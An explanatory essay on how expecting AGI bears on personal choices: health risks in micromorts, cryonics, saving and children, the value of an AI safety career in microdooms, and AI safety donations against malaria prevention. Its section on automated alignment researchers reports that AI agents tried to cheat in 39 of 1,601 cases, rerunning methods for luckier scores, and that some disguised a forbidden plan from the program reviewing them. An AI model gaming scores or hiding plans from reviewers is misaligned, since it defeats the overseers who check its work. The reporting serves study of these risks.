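| Person and measure | Extra chance of living to AGI | Gain in an ordinary future | Gain counting only the years before AGI | Length of life after AGI that would match the ordinary gain |
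|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, seat belt | 1,000 micromorts | 16 days | 4 days | 70 years |
| Age 25, healthy habit | 800 micromorts | 1 year | 3 days | 2,500 years |
| Age 60, seat belt | 700 micromorts | 5 days | 3 days | 15 years |
| Age 60, healthy habit | 27,000 micromorts | 1 year | 12 weeks | 60 years |

The last column shows how many extra years of life AGI would have to bring for a measure to be worth more than it would be without AGI. The 25-year-old's habit adds 800 in a million to his chance of reaching AGI, which is halved for the risk that AGI kills him. He would therefore need about 2,500 extra years to make up for the lost year, while the 60-year-old needs only about 60. So a 60-year-old who expects AGI in 20 years, and thinks it could bring a long life, has more reason than usual to treat his blood pressure. A 25-year-old has more reason than usual to wear a seat belt, but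 less reason to adopt habits that mainly protect him in old age.

Someone who expects a long enough life can avoid this conclusion, but will then find it hard to justify any risk. The simulation's creator pointed out that for a person who expects to live a million years after AGI, a day's skiing shortens life by about a year on average, and said he didn't value skiing that much. A reader of *How much should we value life* objected that a large enough number of years could justify almost any precaution, and doubted that such numbers reflect what people want. The reader thought that most people value distant years less than near ones. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, even an endless life is worth only 100 years counted in full. That is enough to make the 60-year-old's habit worth more than usual, but far too little to do the same for the 25-year-old's.

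The example assumes that AGI is certain, but nobody should be certain of its date. Suppose the 25-year-old thinks there is a 30% chance of an ordinary future without AGI. That possibility alone means the habit gains him 30% of a year, or nearly four months, which is far more than the three days he gains before AGI in the other 70% of cases. So even someone fairly confident of AGI within 20 years has good reason not to smoke. A 70% chance of AGI reduces the value of a healthy habit by about 70%, and the habit would be nearly worthless only if he were almost sure of AGI.

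### Cryonics

Cryonics means storing a body or brain at a very low temperature after death, in the hope that future technology can revive the person. The LessWrong post estimates its value for someone born around 2000 by multiplying three guesses. There is a 2% chance of dying before AGI, a 25% chance that the brain is then mostly intact, and a 10% chance that a utopia comes about and its inhabitants manage to revive people:

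2% × 25% × 10% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

According to the post, not signing up adds a total of 500 micromorts of risk over the whole period before AGI, about as much as not wearing a seat belt for ten years.

A commenter noticed that this comparison was unfair to cryonics. The 10% for cryonics includes the chance that a utopia happens at all. The figures for seat belts and motorcycles leave that chance out, although surviving until AGI has the same enormous benefit only if AGI goes well. The author agreed and suggested a second unit, the "microutopia", which is a one-in-a-million chance of living in a utopia. Multiplying the micromorts avoided before AGI by the chance of utopia converts them to microutopias. The cryonics figure already includes that chance, so it stays at 500.

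If the chance of utopia is 50%, and people in it have a 20% chance of being able to revive the dead, the overall chance of revival is 10%. Wearing a seat belt for twenty years saves 1,000 micromorts, which is worth 500 microutopias (one-in-a-million chances of reaching utopia), the same as cryonics. If the chance of utopia is only 10% but revival is certain to work there, cryonics is still worth 500 microutopias, while the seat belt is worth 100.

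The correction makes the units match, but the probabilities are still guesses. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so the chance that cryonics will work could be close to zero. It is also expensive, whereas wearing a seat belt costs nothing extra. As the post says, the estimate is more favourable for older people. If the 60-year-old has a one-in-three chance of dying before AGI and a 50% chance that his brain is then intact, the same 10% gives nearly 17,000 micromorts.

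### Advice on health, money and children

Most published advice for people who expect AGI soon recommends a fairly normal life. In the 2023 post *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an ordinary future could still happen, and that people who assume otherwise soon find living that way stressful and empty. He recalls that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks staying healthy and forming good habits are among the few preparations that would help in almost any future.

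Levin tells people to avoid motorcycles, binge drinking and hard drugs, since by dying early they might lose far more than the usual 45 or so years of life. He also advises patients to treat a doctor's "never" as "not for 5-20 years", and often to put staying alive ahead of risky treatments that promise a cure today. Waiting could be sensible for someone whose condition is stable and whose treatment might kill them. But if AGI arrives later or medicine advances more slowly than he expects, they may spend decades with a disability they could have treated.

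*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparing for emergencies. Such preparation helps only in disasters that are severe but survivable, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack, because it is no use if AI kills everyone and isn't needed if life goes on as normal.

Advice on saving is more divided. Levin tells people in their thirties or younger that they will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050, because by then they will probably be either much richer or dead. Readers replied that people will need capital if AI makes their labour worthless. Levin doubted that most of them could save enough in time, but agreed that they should have an emergency fund. Benjamin Todd also included saving and investing in his advice on preparing for AGI in a 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute Podcast.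 thezvi would save most of what he would save in a normal world, partly because Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. He advises against large debts, apart from a mortgage, because they may well fall due before anything dramatic happens.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes saving a percentage of the normal amount equal to the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. If AGI and transformative AI are the same thing, someone who plans to retire that year would save 40% of the normal amount. According to the post, this may be slightly too little, since in some futures people would survive, lose their jobs and still need money.

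Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, once wrote that he was saving for retirement and raising his children as if the future would resemble the recent past, even though he expected AI to change the world. In *Donating 80 while it still counts*, he describes three possible futures and says his savings would improve his life in only one of them, a basically normal world, which he now thinks is unlikely. He and his family are now drawing down their savings to donate more.

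People disagree most about children. thezvi says that having them still makes sense, because he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. One commenter on *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* was very reluctant to have them because AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, which would be worse for a child than an early death. *Mourning a life without AI* says that AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and that its writer probably won't get to raise a family in a world like today's. A reader replied that the writer had a better than 90% chance of raising one in a fairly normal way if he wanted to. They disagreed mostly about AI, since the reader put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%.

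Levin advises women not to rush into having children, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make it about as routine for women in their forties as it is today for women in their thirties. He gives no evidence for this, and *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* disagrees with this advice more than with any of his other ten suggestions. It is also riskier than his advice to spend more and save less, because someone who saved too little can work longer or live on less, while a woman who waited for a treatment that never came may no longer be able to have children.

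## What one career in AI safety changes

Health measures mostly help the person who takes them, whereas everyone alive shares the benefit of a career in AI safety. A 2023 LessWrong post on microdooms uses three models to estimate the size of that benefit, with results from 10 to 286 microdooms averted per career. The post describes these models as extremely naive.

### The three models

The simplest model assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, and that expanding the field to 10,000 would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If every newcomer contributes the same amount, each averts about ten microdooms:

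10% ÷ (10,000 − 350) = about 0.001%, or 10 microdooms

The second model assumes diminishing returns and an ideal workforce of 100,000 people, who together would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. This formula reproduces its result, with n for the number of people in the field and ln for the natural logarithm:

risk reduction = 0.2 × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

A logarithm grows by the same amount each time n doubles, so every doubling of the field removes about 1.2 percentage points of risk. With 350 people the reduction is 10.181%, and with 351 it is 10.186%. The extra person therefore averts about 49 microdooms.

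The third model allows some people to be more useful than others. It assumes that the 350 people already in the field are together cutting the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. Each person then averts an average of 286 microdooms (100,000 ÷ 350). The median person averts only 31, and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is still below the average. The top 35 people avert an average of about 2,600 each.

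The figure of 286 microdooms is an average over the 350 people already in the field, not the effect of adding one more person. Under the logarithmic model, the average is nearly the same, at 291, but the next person to join averts only 49.

If newcomers vary as much as people already in the field, the typical newcomer averts about five microdooms in the logarithmic model, while a few avert hundreds. A forum user who made a similar calculation argued that people can't know in advance where they will fall, so they should use the average and leave the field if they turn out to be ordinary. A reader replied that people can often make a decent guess, because someone with published research and a place on a top PhD programme is much more likely to be one of the few with a large impact.

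Nearly all the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how much risk 350 or 100,000 people remove, or whether a tenth of them do 90% of the good. Only the number of people comes from anything like a count, and *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives a similar figure, about 400. The most important guess in the logarithmic model is the 20 percentage points, because halving it halves the answer. The ideal size matters less, since raising it from 100,000 to ten million only lowers the result from 49 to 35.

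The formula also implies that the first person who ever worked on AI safety cut the chance of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points, or 12,000 microdooms. That is hard to believe, which is a reason not to trust the formula much even for larger numbers of people.

### How many people work on AI safety

The field has grown a lot since 2023, so one more person adds less. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked on AI safety full time in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, found about 600 people doing technical research and 500 doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, counting part-timers as fractions of a person. For a field of 1,100 people, the logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms per extra career instead of 49.

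The true number is probably higher. The person who made the count checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an intuitive guess. He listed 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, while one reader thought there were more than 40. Another reader noticed his estimates for past years had gone up with each revision, and suggested the latest total might be 50–100% too low. Counts of safety organisations also miss people who do safety research elsewhere. In one tally of safety papers from 2026, only 150 of 954 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them.

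*What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a broader estimate that "a few thousand people" work on the most important risks from AGI. It adds that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

| People in the field | Where the number comes from | Microdooms averted by one more career | Expected lives saved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 2023 post | 49 | 395,000 |
| 1,100 | 2025 count | 16 | 126,000 |
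| 1,400 | 2025 count plus a year of growth | 12 | 99,000 |
| 2,200 | 2025 count doubled | 8 | 63,000 |
| 3,000 | "a few thousand" | 6 | 46,000 |
| 11,000 | 2025 count plus ten years of growth | 1.6 | 13,000 |

The rows with growth assume that technical work keeps expanding by 21% a year and non-technical work by 30%, the rates that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found. The last row matters to anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s. By then, a person who joins today will be one of many, and most of the work that decides the outcome may come from people who haven't started yet. Her early years still count for more than the table shows, because the field will have been much smaller then.

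### What the career does for the person herself

If a career averts ten microdooms, as in the linear model, and every existential catastrophe would kill everyone, the career lowers the person's own risk of death by ten micromorts. A driver gets the same protection from wearing a seat belt for ten weeks, by the estimate used in the health section. At $10 per micromort, this reduction in her own risk is worth $100 to the person who pursues the career.

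Across 8 billion people, the same ten microdooms amount to 80,000 expected lives. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, so she saves about one life per hour in expectation. Her own share of the benefit is worth about an eighth of a cent per hour.

For someone who cares only about herself, the extra safety isn't worth a total lifetime pay cut of more than $100. Even at 286 microdooms, the career would protect her only as much as wearing a seat belt for five and a half years. She might still take a safety job because she likes the work or the salary, but it would be a mistake to take it for the sake of her own survival.

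Saving 80,000 lives on average is a strong reason for an altruist to consider the job, but she is very unlikely to save anyone. Ten microdooms is a one-in-100,000 chance that her career prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the other 99,999 cases, either the catastrophe happens anyway or other people would have prevented it without her. She will almost certainly never know which case she was in.

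### How the answer changes with beliefs about AI

The microdooms post assumes that the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. Someone who accepts the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey can't use the post's logarithmic model without adjusting it, because no workforce can remove 20 percentage points from a 10% risk.

A reader of another career calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested an approach that avoids this problem. He assumed that each doubling of the total effort removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is, perhaps 5–10%. One person who joins a field of 1,100 adds about 0.131% of a doubling. If a doubling removes 5% of a 10% risk, she averts

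0.131% × 5% × 10% = about 6.6 microdooms.

This table does the same for other beliefs. The last row is an invented example of someone who thinks that AI is extremely dangerous and that safety research hardly helps.

| Belief | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk removed by a doubling | Microdooms averted | Expected lives saved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters | 0.12% | 5% | 0.08 | 630 |
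| Median AI researcher | 10% | 5% | 6.6 | 52,000 |
| Worried experts | 20% | 5% | 13 | 105,000 |
| Pessimist about alignment | 90% | 0.5% | 5.9 | 47,000 |

The post claims that one more career averts at least one microdoom in every model. This is false for the sceptical forecasters, whose figure is less than a tenth of that. On their figure, a career in AI safety reduces a person's own risk of death about as much as wearing a seat belt for half a day. It would still save 630 lives in expectation, a remarkable achievement for one person, if doubling the field removed 5% of the risk. But the sceptics have no reason to accept that 5%. If they think people would fix most problems without a special safety field, doubling the field might remove much less.

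The career calculation that prompted this suggestion assumed only a 20% chance of AGI arriving within 20 years. Its author found that safety work would stop looking valuable to him only if he were confident of several things at once: that the field will have plenty of people, that it will very probably fail, and that humanity will soon die out in any case. But this conclusion rests largely on counting enormous numbers of future people, and a critic pointed out that the same step makes many other careers look extremely valuable too. That step therefore doesn't help anyone choose between AI safety and, say, preventing engineered pandemics.

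The estimate also depends on how long she expects the danger to last. Suppose her work averts ten microdooms over the next decade and the danger then ends. Her total is ten. But if humanity faces a 10% risk in each of the following nine decades, it has only a 39% chance of surviving them all, and her work averts about four microdooms overall. Someone who counts only people alive today can mostly ignore this, since few of them would live to see the later decades.

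### Safety work that makes AI more dangerous

Some safety work may do harm, though the calculations so far have assumed that it helps. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of the effective altruism movement's worries about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and so to speed up AI progress. Safety researchers also did much of the early work on training models with people's ratings of their answers, the method that later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use. Fixing a model's tendency to make things up likewise makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

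Other harms are possible. A visible safety team may reassure governments that someone is handling the problem, and its members have reasons to speak well of their employers. Researchers who fix small failures may remove warnings that would have led people to slow AI development. A campaign that slows AI only in countries that care about safety could let the others take the lead.

The size of these effects is unknown, but simple arithmetic shows how much harm would cancel the benefit. If a career has a 75% chance of averting 16 microdooms and a 25% chance of adding 16, it still averts eight on average. At even odds, the average is zero. A small chance of a much larger harm can also cancel the benefit, as when a career has a 90% chance of averting 16 microdooms and a 10% chance of adding 144.

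Defenders of safety work reply that only a lot of unintended harm could outweigh the benefit of making extinction less likely. This is fair if the work does make extinction less likely, but that is the point in dispute. A better answer is that the risk of harm varies from job to job, and a person can choose among them. Testing models for dangerous abilities on behalf of a government is unlikely to speed AI up much, but making an AI company's next product more obedient might, and a person should count that against the job before taking it.

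### Who would have done the job otherwise

The models estimate the effect of adding one person to the field, but taking a job doesn't necessarily add one. Suppose an employer hires a woman who would avert 16 microdooms and turns down a candidate who is 90% as good. If the runner-up takes a job in advertising, the woman has added only the difference between them, 1.6 microdooms. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, she has added all 16. The runner-up might also take a different safety job and displace someone else, in which case the woman's effect also depends on what that person does instead.

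So her effect depends on whether AI safety is short of people or of positions for them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can supervise them.

MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said many talented junior people were trying to enter the field, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality of the work fell. Organisations with money to spend therefore hired only people who needed little supervision. Policy work most lacked people who had worked in government and knew how it makes decisions. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers had most trouble finding people who could take charge of a project on their own.

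These are impressions from a small number of interviews, and MATS has an interest in the results because it raises money to train people. But its main finding, that training more beginners isn't enough, is not especially convenient for an organisation that trains them.

Acceptance rates also suggest that places are scarce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) describes the selection for its summer 2026 programme:

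| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In 2022 MATS accepted about a third of its applicants. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, accepts around 3% and says comparable programmes accept between 1% and 5%.

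A low acceptance rate means that the person who gets the last place usually adds less than one researcher, though it doesn't mean that the work is worth little. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 63 went on a waiting list. If someone with an offer had never applied, the place would probably have gone to one of those 63, whom a mentor had already judged good enough to consider. The mentors' judgement is also imperfect, since even the best assessments predict candidates' later work only moderately well.

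People who finish the training still face competition for jobs. By one forum estimate, research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 found work in AI safety, but the programme was very selective and fewer people were finishing fellowships then.

However, some evidence suggests that a strong applicant can add a whole worker to the field instead of taking a job someone else would have filled. Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for because too few applicants meet their standards. Employers in the field also leave some posts empty for months rather than risk hiring the wrong person, even though one safety organisation received 670 applications for a single job.

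This situation most increases the impact of experienced people. Suppose a senior researcher can supervise three juniors whom the field would otherwise turn away. By joining, she adds four people rather than one, which at 16 microdooms each comes to about 63. A beginner who needs a supervisor uses some of the field's scarcest resource, supervisors' time. Volunteers can take up staff time too. If the woman with ten free hours a week offers them to a policy group, and someone there has to spend two hours finding her tasks and checking the results, she helps overall only if her ten hours achieve more than those two would have.

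### Research that would have happened anyway

A researcher can fill a job that would have stayed empty and still change little, because someone else would have found the same result later. Most papers also attract few readers, and most of the rest soon lose their influence, as one reader of the microdooms post pointed out.

How much it matters that someone else would eventually have made the same discovery depends on when AGI arrives. If they would have made it three years later, the first researcher has helped only if AGI arrives during those three years. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply roughly a 2% chance of AGI in each year of the 2040s, so a three-year head start then would have about a 6% chance of mattering. For someone who expects AGI in 2028, almost any delay would make the result too late to help. People who expect AGI soon therefore have less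 reason to worry that others would have done their research eventually.

People considering AI safety work have more reason to worry that AI will do it first. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on AI agents that did better than human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The paper describes progress on alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Because AI is about to remove that bottleneck, the shortage of researchers isn't a good reason to join the field.

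### What automated researchers can do

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving users, flattering them and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, invented a training method, and used it to train a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model, and the agents used the score to decide what to try next.

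The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of it, depending on the problem. They also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips on which they trained the models, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

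The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' figure uses the best of about 150 attempts in each run, while the human figure is the average for a few ideas that nobody had a chance to test and improve. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, and says that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

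A different result should worry newcomers more. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so on these problems the agents didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to begin.

In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it reached a score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is encouraging for a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next.

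But every one of these problems came with a way to measure success. The study doesn't show that agents can handle failures too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, or cases where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Those are the cases that worry many safety researchers most, because an AI cleverer than its supervisors could produce them deliberately. The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some improvements may have had side effects, since the small models scored worse at following instructions after training on each of the ten problems. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases.

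A monitor found that the agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by running the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported, but somebody has to check for cheating, and a more capable agent might hide it better.

### What automation means for someone about to start

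Automation could make one more person either more or less useful. Under the logarithmic model, if AI tools make everyone in the field ten times as productive, a newcomer does ten times as much work, but so do the other 1,100, and she still averts 16 microdooms. If AI agents instead do as much research as 10,000 people, without needing anyone to direct them, she is one of the equivalent of about 11,000 workers and averts only 1.6. Total risk falls by about four percentage points in both cases.

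For problems with a good test, the August study looks more like the second case. A newcomer who mainly proposes training methods and runs experiments on them is competing with an agent that costs $4 an hour. Other work is closer to the first case, since Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests and to refine what the agents find. The study doesn't address policy work, which made up nearly half of the field in the 2025 count.

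The employers whom MATS interviewed had already noticed that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than beginners, who often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge which research was worth doing. This makes the shortage of supervisors worse, because people usually learn that judgement by doing the routine work first.

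Beginners can still contribute. Chen and colleagues did their study in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Over 65% of these fellows have published work from the programme. But they had mentors and access that most applicants never get, so their record is weak evidence of what someone who can't find a supervisor could do.

Timing may be the hardest problem for a student who hasn't started training. If she needs three years to become useful, she will enter the field in late 2029. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast, an AI that does research better than any human will probably have existed for about two years. If the slower forecasts are right, she will have decades to learn the judgement that employers now find scarce.

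## Five thousand dollars for malaria prevention or for AI safety

Someone who can't find a supervisor or a job in AI safety can still pay for other people's work. The woman with $5,000 a year to spare could give it to a safety organisation or to malaria prevention, which has much better evidence behind it.

As with a career, her own share of the benefit is tiny. If AI safety work averts one microdoom per million dollars, her $5,000 buys her five cents' worth of safety. Almost all the benefit of either donation goes to strangers, so how much she values them compared with herself matters only in deciding whether to donate.

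### What the money does against malaria

GiveWell, a research group that looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply, recommends four programmes. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates what the money it directed to them from 2022 to 2024 achieved:

| Programme | Cost of helping one child | Cost per life saved | GiveWell's view of the evidence |
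|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 a year | $3,500 | Very strong |
| Cash for parents who get a baby vaccinated | $146 | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |

A $5,000 donation saves about one life by buying cheap malaria protection for hundreds of children, nearly all of whom would have survived without it. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives an example for malaria medicine in Nigeria. A monthly course costs $1.37 and a child takes 4.4 on average, so protecting a child for a season costs about $6, and $3,000 protects about 500 children. About 70% of malaria deaths happen during the season, and the medicine prevents an estimated 46% of those, or 32% of the year's total. If three of the 500 children would otherwise die of malaria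 that year, the $3,000 saves one of them. The full estimate also accounts for how a donation changes what other funders pay for.

Researchers have tested the most important step, whether protected children die less often. In five randomised trials with about 200,000 participants, nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17%. Most of those trials are decades old, and many mosquitoes have since become resistant to the insecticide, so nets may be somewhat less effective today. GiveWell (2026) has recommended more than $500 million for malaria medicine, mostly in West Africa, where it is confident that the drugs work. The evidence for them is less settled in eastern and southern Africa.

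These costs are averages, and an additional dollar probably does less good. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants that it expected to be at least 8 times as good as its benchmark, while its average grant was 16 times as good. If the same gap applies to saving lives, saving one more life may cost closer to $10,000 than $5,000. AI safety would then need to do less good per dollar to match malaria prevention, so $5,000 per life is a demanding standard.

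### The break-even point

One microdoom equals at most 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. At $5,000 per life, preventing that many deaths from malaria would cost

8,000 × $5,000 = $40 million.

If AI safety work can avert a microdoom for less than $40 million, it saves the lives of people alive today more cheaply than malaria prevention does. A $5,000 donation to AI safety matches the same donation to malaria prevention if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 8 billion. If only half of existential catastrophes kill everyone and the rest kill nobody, the break-even price per microdoom falls to $20 million.

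The career estimates from the previous section show how the answer depends on how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is and how much of that risk they think doubling the field would remove. Suppose that employing one more safety researcher costs a round $200,000 a year, including support staff and computing, or $8 million over a 40-year career.

| Belief | Microdooms averted per career | Cost per microdoom | Cost per present life saved |
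|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters (0.12% risk, 5% removed) | 0.08 | $100 million | $12,700 |
| Median AI researcher (10% risk, 5% removed) | 6.6 | $1.2 million | $150 |
| Worried experts (20% risk, 5% removed) | 13 | $610,000 | $76 |
| Pessimist about alignment (90% risk, 0.5% removed) | 5.9 | $1.4 million | $170 |

On the sceptics' figures, malaria prevention is about two and a half times as good as AI safety. On all the others, AI safety is better by a factor of roughly 30 or more. But the 5% of the risk that doubling the field is supposed to remove is a guess, and it matters as much as the size of the risk. Someone who accepts a 10% risk should still prefer malaria prevention if doubling the field would remove less than about 0.15% of that risk. The table's figures also hold only if the money adds a researcher to the field and the work does more good than harm.

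A catastrophe would also cut short the lives that nets save. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* recalled that GiveWell treats a saved life as about 40 extra years, and said that malaria prevention is worth an eighth as much if extinction is five years away. The reduction is that large only if extinction is certain. With a 10% chance of extinction in five years, a child saved from malaria would live another 36.5 years on average, so the value of saving them falls by about 9%.

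### Published estimates of what AI safety money achieves

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews ways to decide how much to pay for a reduction in existential risk, and lists randomised trials as impossible. Nobody can run history twice, with and without a grant, so every figure here comes from somebody's judgement.

The same commenter who worried about short timelines thought that work on slowing AI down could cost as little as $1 million per hundredth of a percentage point of risk. That is $10,000 per microdoom, or $1.25 per life. Other estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum are far higher. A proposed fund aimed to remove a hundredth of a percentage point for $100 million to $1 billion, or $125 to $1,250 per life. An older calculation assumes that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of a 10% risk, at $375 per life.

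All these estimates put AI safety well ahead of malaria prevention, but they aren't independent of each other. They come from a small group of people who mostly already favoured AI safety work, and several start from the same guesses about the total risk.

They also apply only up to some level of spending. In the comments on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a reader who had worked on such models said that AI safety beat GiveWell's charities on present lives, but only for about the first $3 billion. The models assumed logarithmic returns, so the cost of each further microdoom rises in proportion to the total already spent. In one set of models, the median cost at the three-billionth dollar was $2.5 million per microdoom. If the same curve continued, the cost would reach $40 million once the field had spent $48 billion.

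The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, commissioned more detailed models of programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition, a workshop and a social event at a large AI conference. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university group and research stipends. The models estimate how relevant each participant's research would be in each future year with and without the programme, and add up the difference in "quality-adjusted research years".

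The professional programmes compared favourably with paying researchers directly. But one reader couldn't tell which important inputs came from participants' answers and which from the center's own opinions, and the center didn't fully endorse the numbers. The student models also leave out any benefit outside technical research.

Comparing AI safety research with malaria prevention requires an estimate of how much risk a year of research removes. Under the median researcher's beliefs in the table, a year of research saves the lives of about 1,300 people alive today, so it beats malaria prevention if it costs less than $6.6 million. Under the sceptics' beliefs, it saves about 16, so it must cost less than $79,000. A cheap programme that produces good researchers could therefore make AI safety the better choice even for a sceptic, if they accept the 5%.

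Rethink Priorities (2026) made a more ambitious comparison. In May, this research group launched a fund that splits donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, including those from AI. The group's *Methodology* explains the model behind the fund. The researchers simulate what each recipient achieves thousands to millions of times, varying the uncertain inputs. They then score the results under several worldviews, which are sets of positions on matters such as how much animals count, how far ahead to look and how much risk to accept. The model divides an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and reduces a recipient's score each time that recipient receives more money.

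The model doesn't produce a single figure for AI safety because the score depends so heavily on the user's worldview. Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, told a reader that giving any weight meaningfully above zero to people living more than 500 years from now makes preventing extinction look very valuable. A reader of an earlier version, *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, had noticed the same thing. For someone who counts only people alive today, future generations add no value, and the result depends on how much risk a grant removes, which Rethink Priorities counts among its uncertain assumptions.

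Nick Laing, another reader, worried that many of the researchers had worked on animals or catastrophes and hardly any on global health, and that this could affect hundreds of small judgements. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities disputed this description of the team but agreed that no organisation in the area is unbiased. He said publishing the assumptions lets critics object to particular ones. That is a good reason to publish them, but few readers will check hundreds of inputs, so Laing's worry remains.

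### Karnofsky's argument against taking the estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thinks a high estimate based on weak evidence deserves much less trust than these comparisons give it. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he imagines that he could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. He also guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he goes by expected value alone, he should let the child drown. Karnofsky concludes that the method is wrong, because it doesn't favour good evidence over a guess. It would also reward charities for secrecy, since details of their work could show that they achieve less than donors hope.

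His solution is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what a person would expect before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the answer should stay to the prior. If both follow a bell curve, the formula is

adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ its variance + estimate ÷ its variance) / (1 ÷ prior's variance + 1 ÷ estimate's variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical case lies from the average. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell.

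Suppose the donor's prior is that giving $5,000 to a charity saves zero lives on average, with a standard deviation of one life. A calculation then suggests that $5,000 for AI safety saves 40 lives (the result at $1 million per microdoom), but it is so rough that the truth could easily be zero or 80. Its standard deviation is therefore 40, and the adjusted estimate is

(0 ÷ 1 + 40 ÷ 1,600) / (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 1,600) = about 0.025 lives.

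If the malaria estimate of one life has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same formula adjusts it to 0.92 lives, nearly 40 times the adjusted figure for AI safety. Raising the AI safety estimate to 400 lives, with a standard deviation of 400, would lower its adjusted figure to 0.0025 lives.

The weakness of this example is that its prior is too narrow. A donation that saves 40 lives lies 40 standard deviations above the average, so the donor has in effect ruled it out in advance. The same prior would rule out the eradication of smallpox, which cost roughly $300 million at the time and has prevented tens of millions of deaths, at well under $100 per life in today's money.

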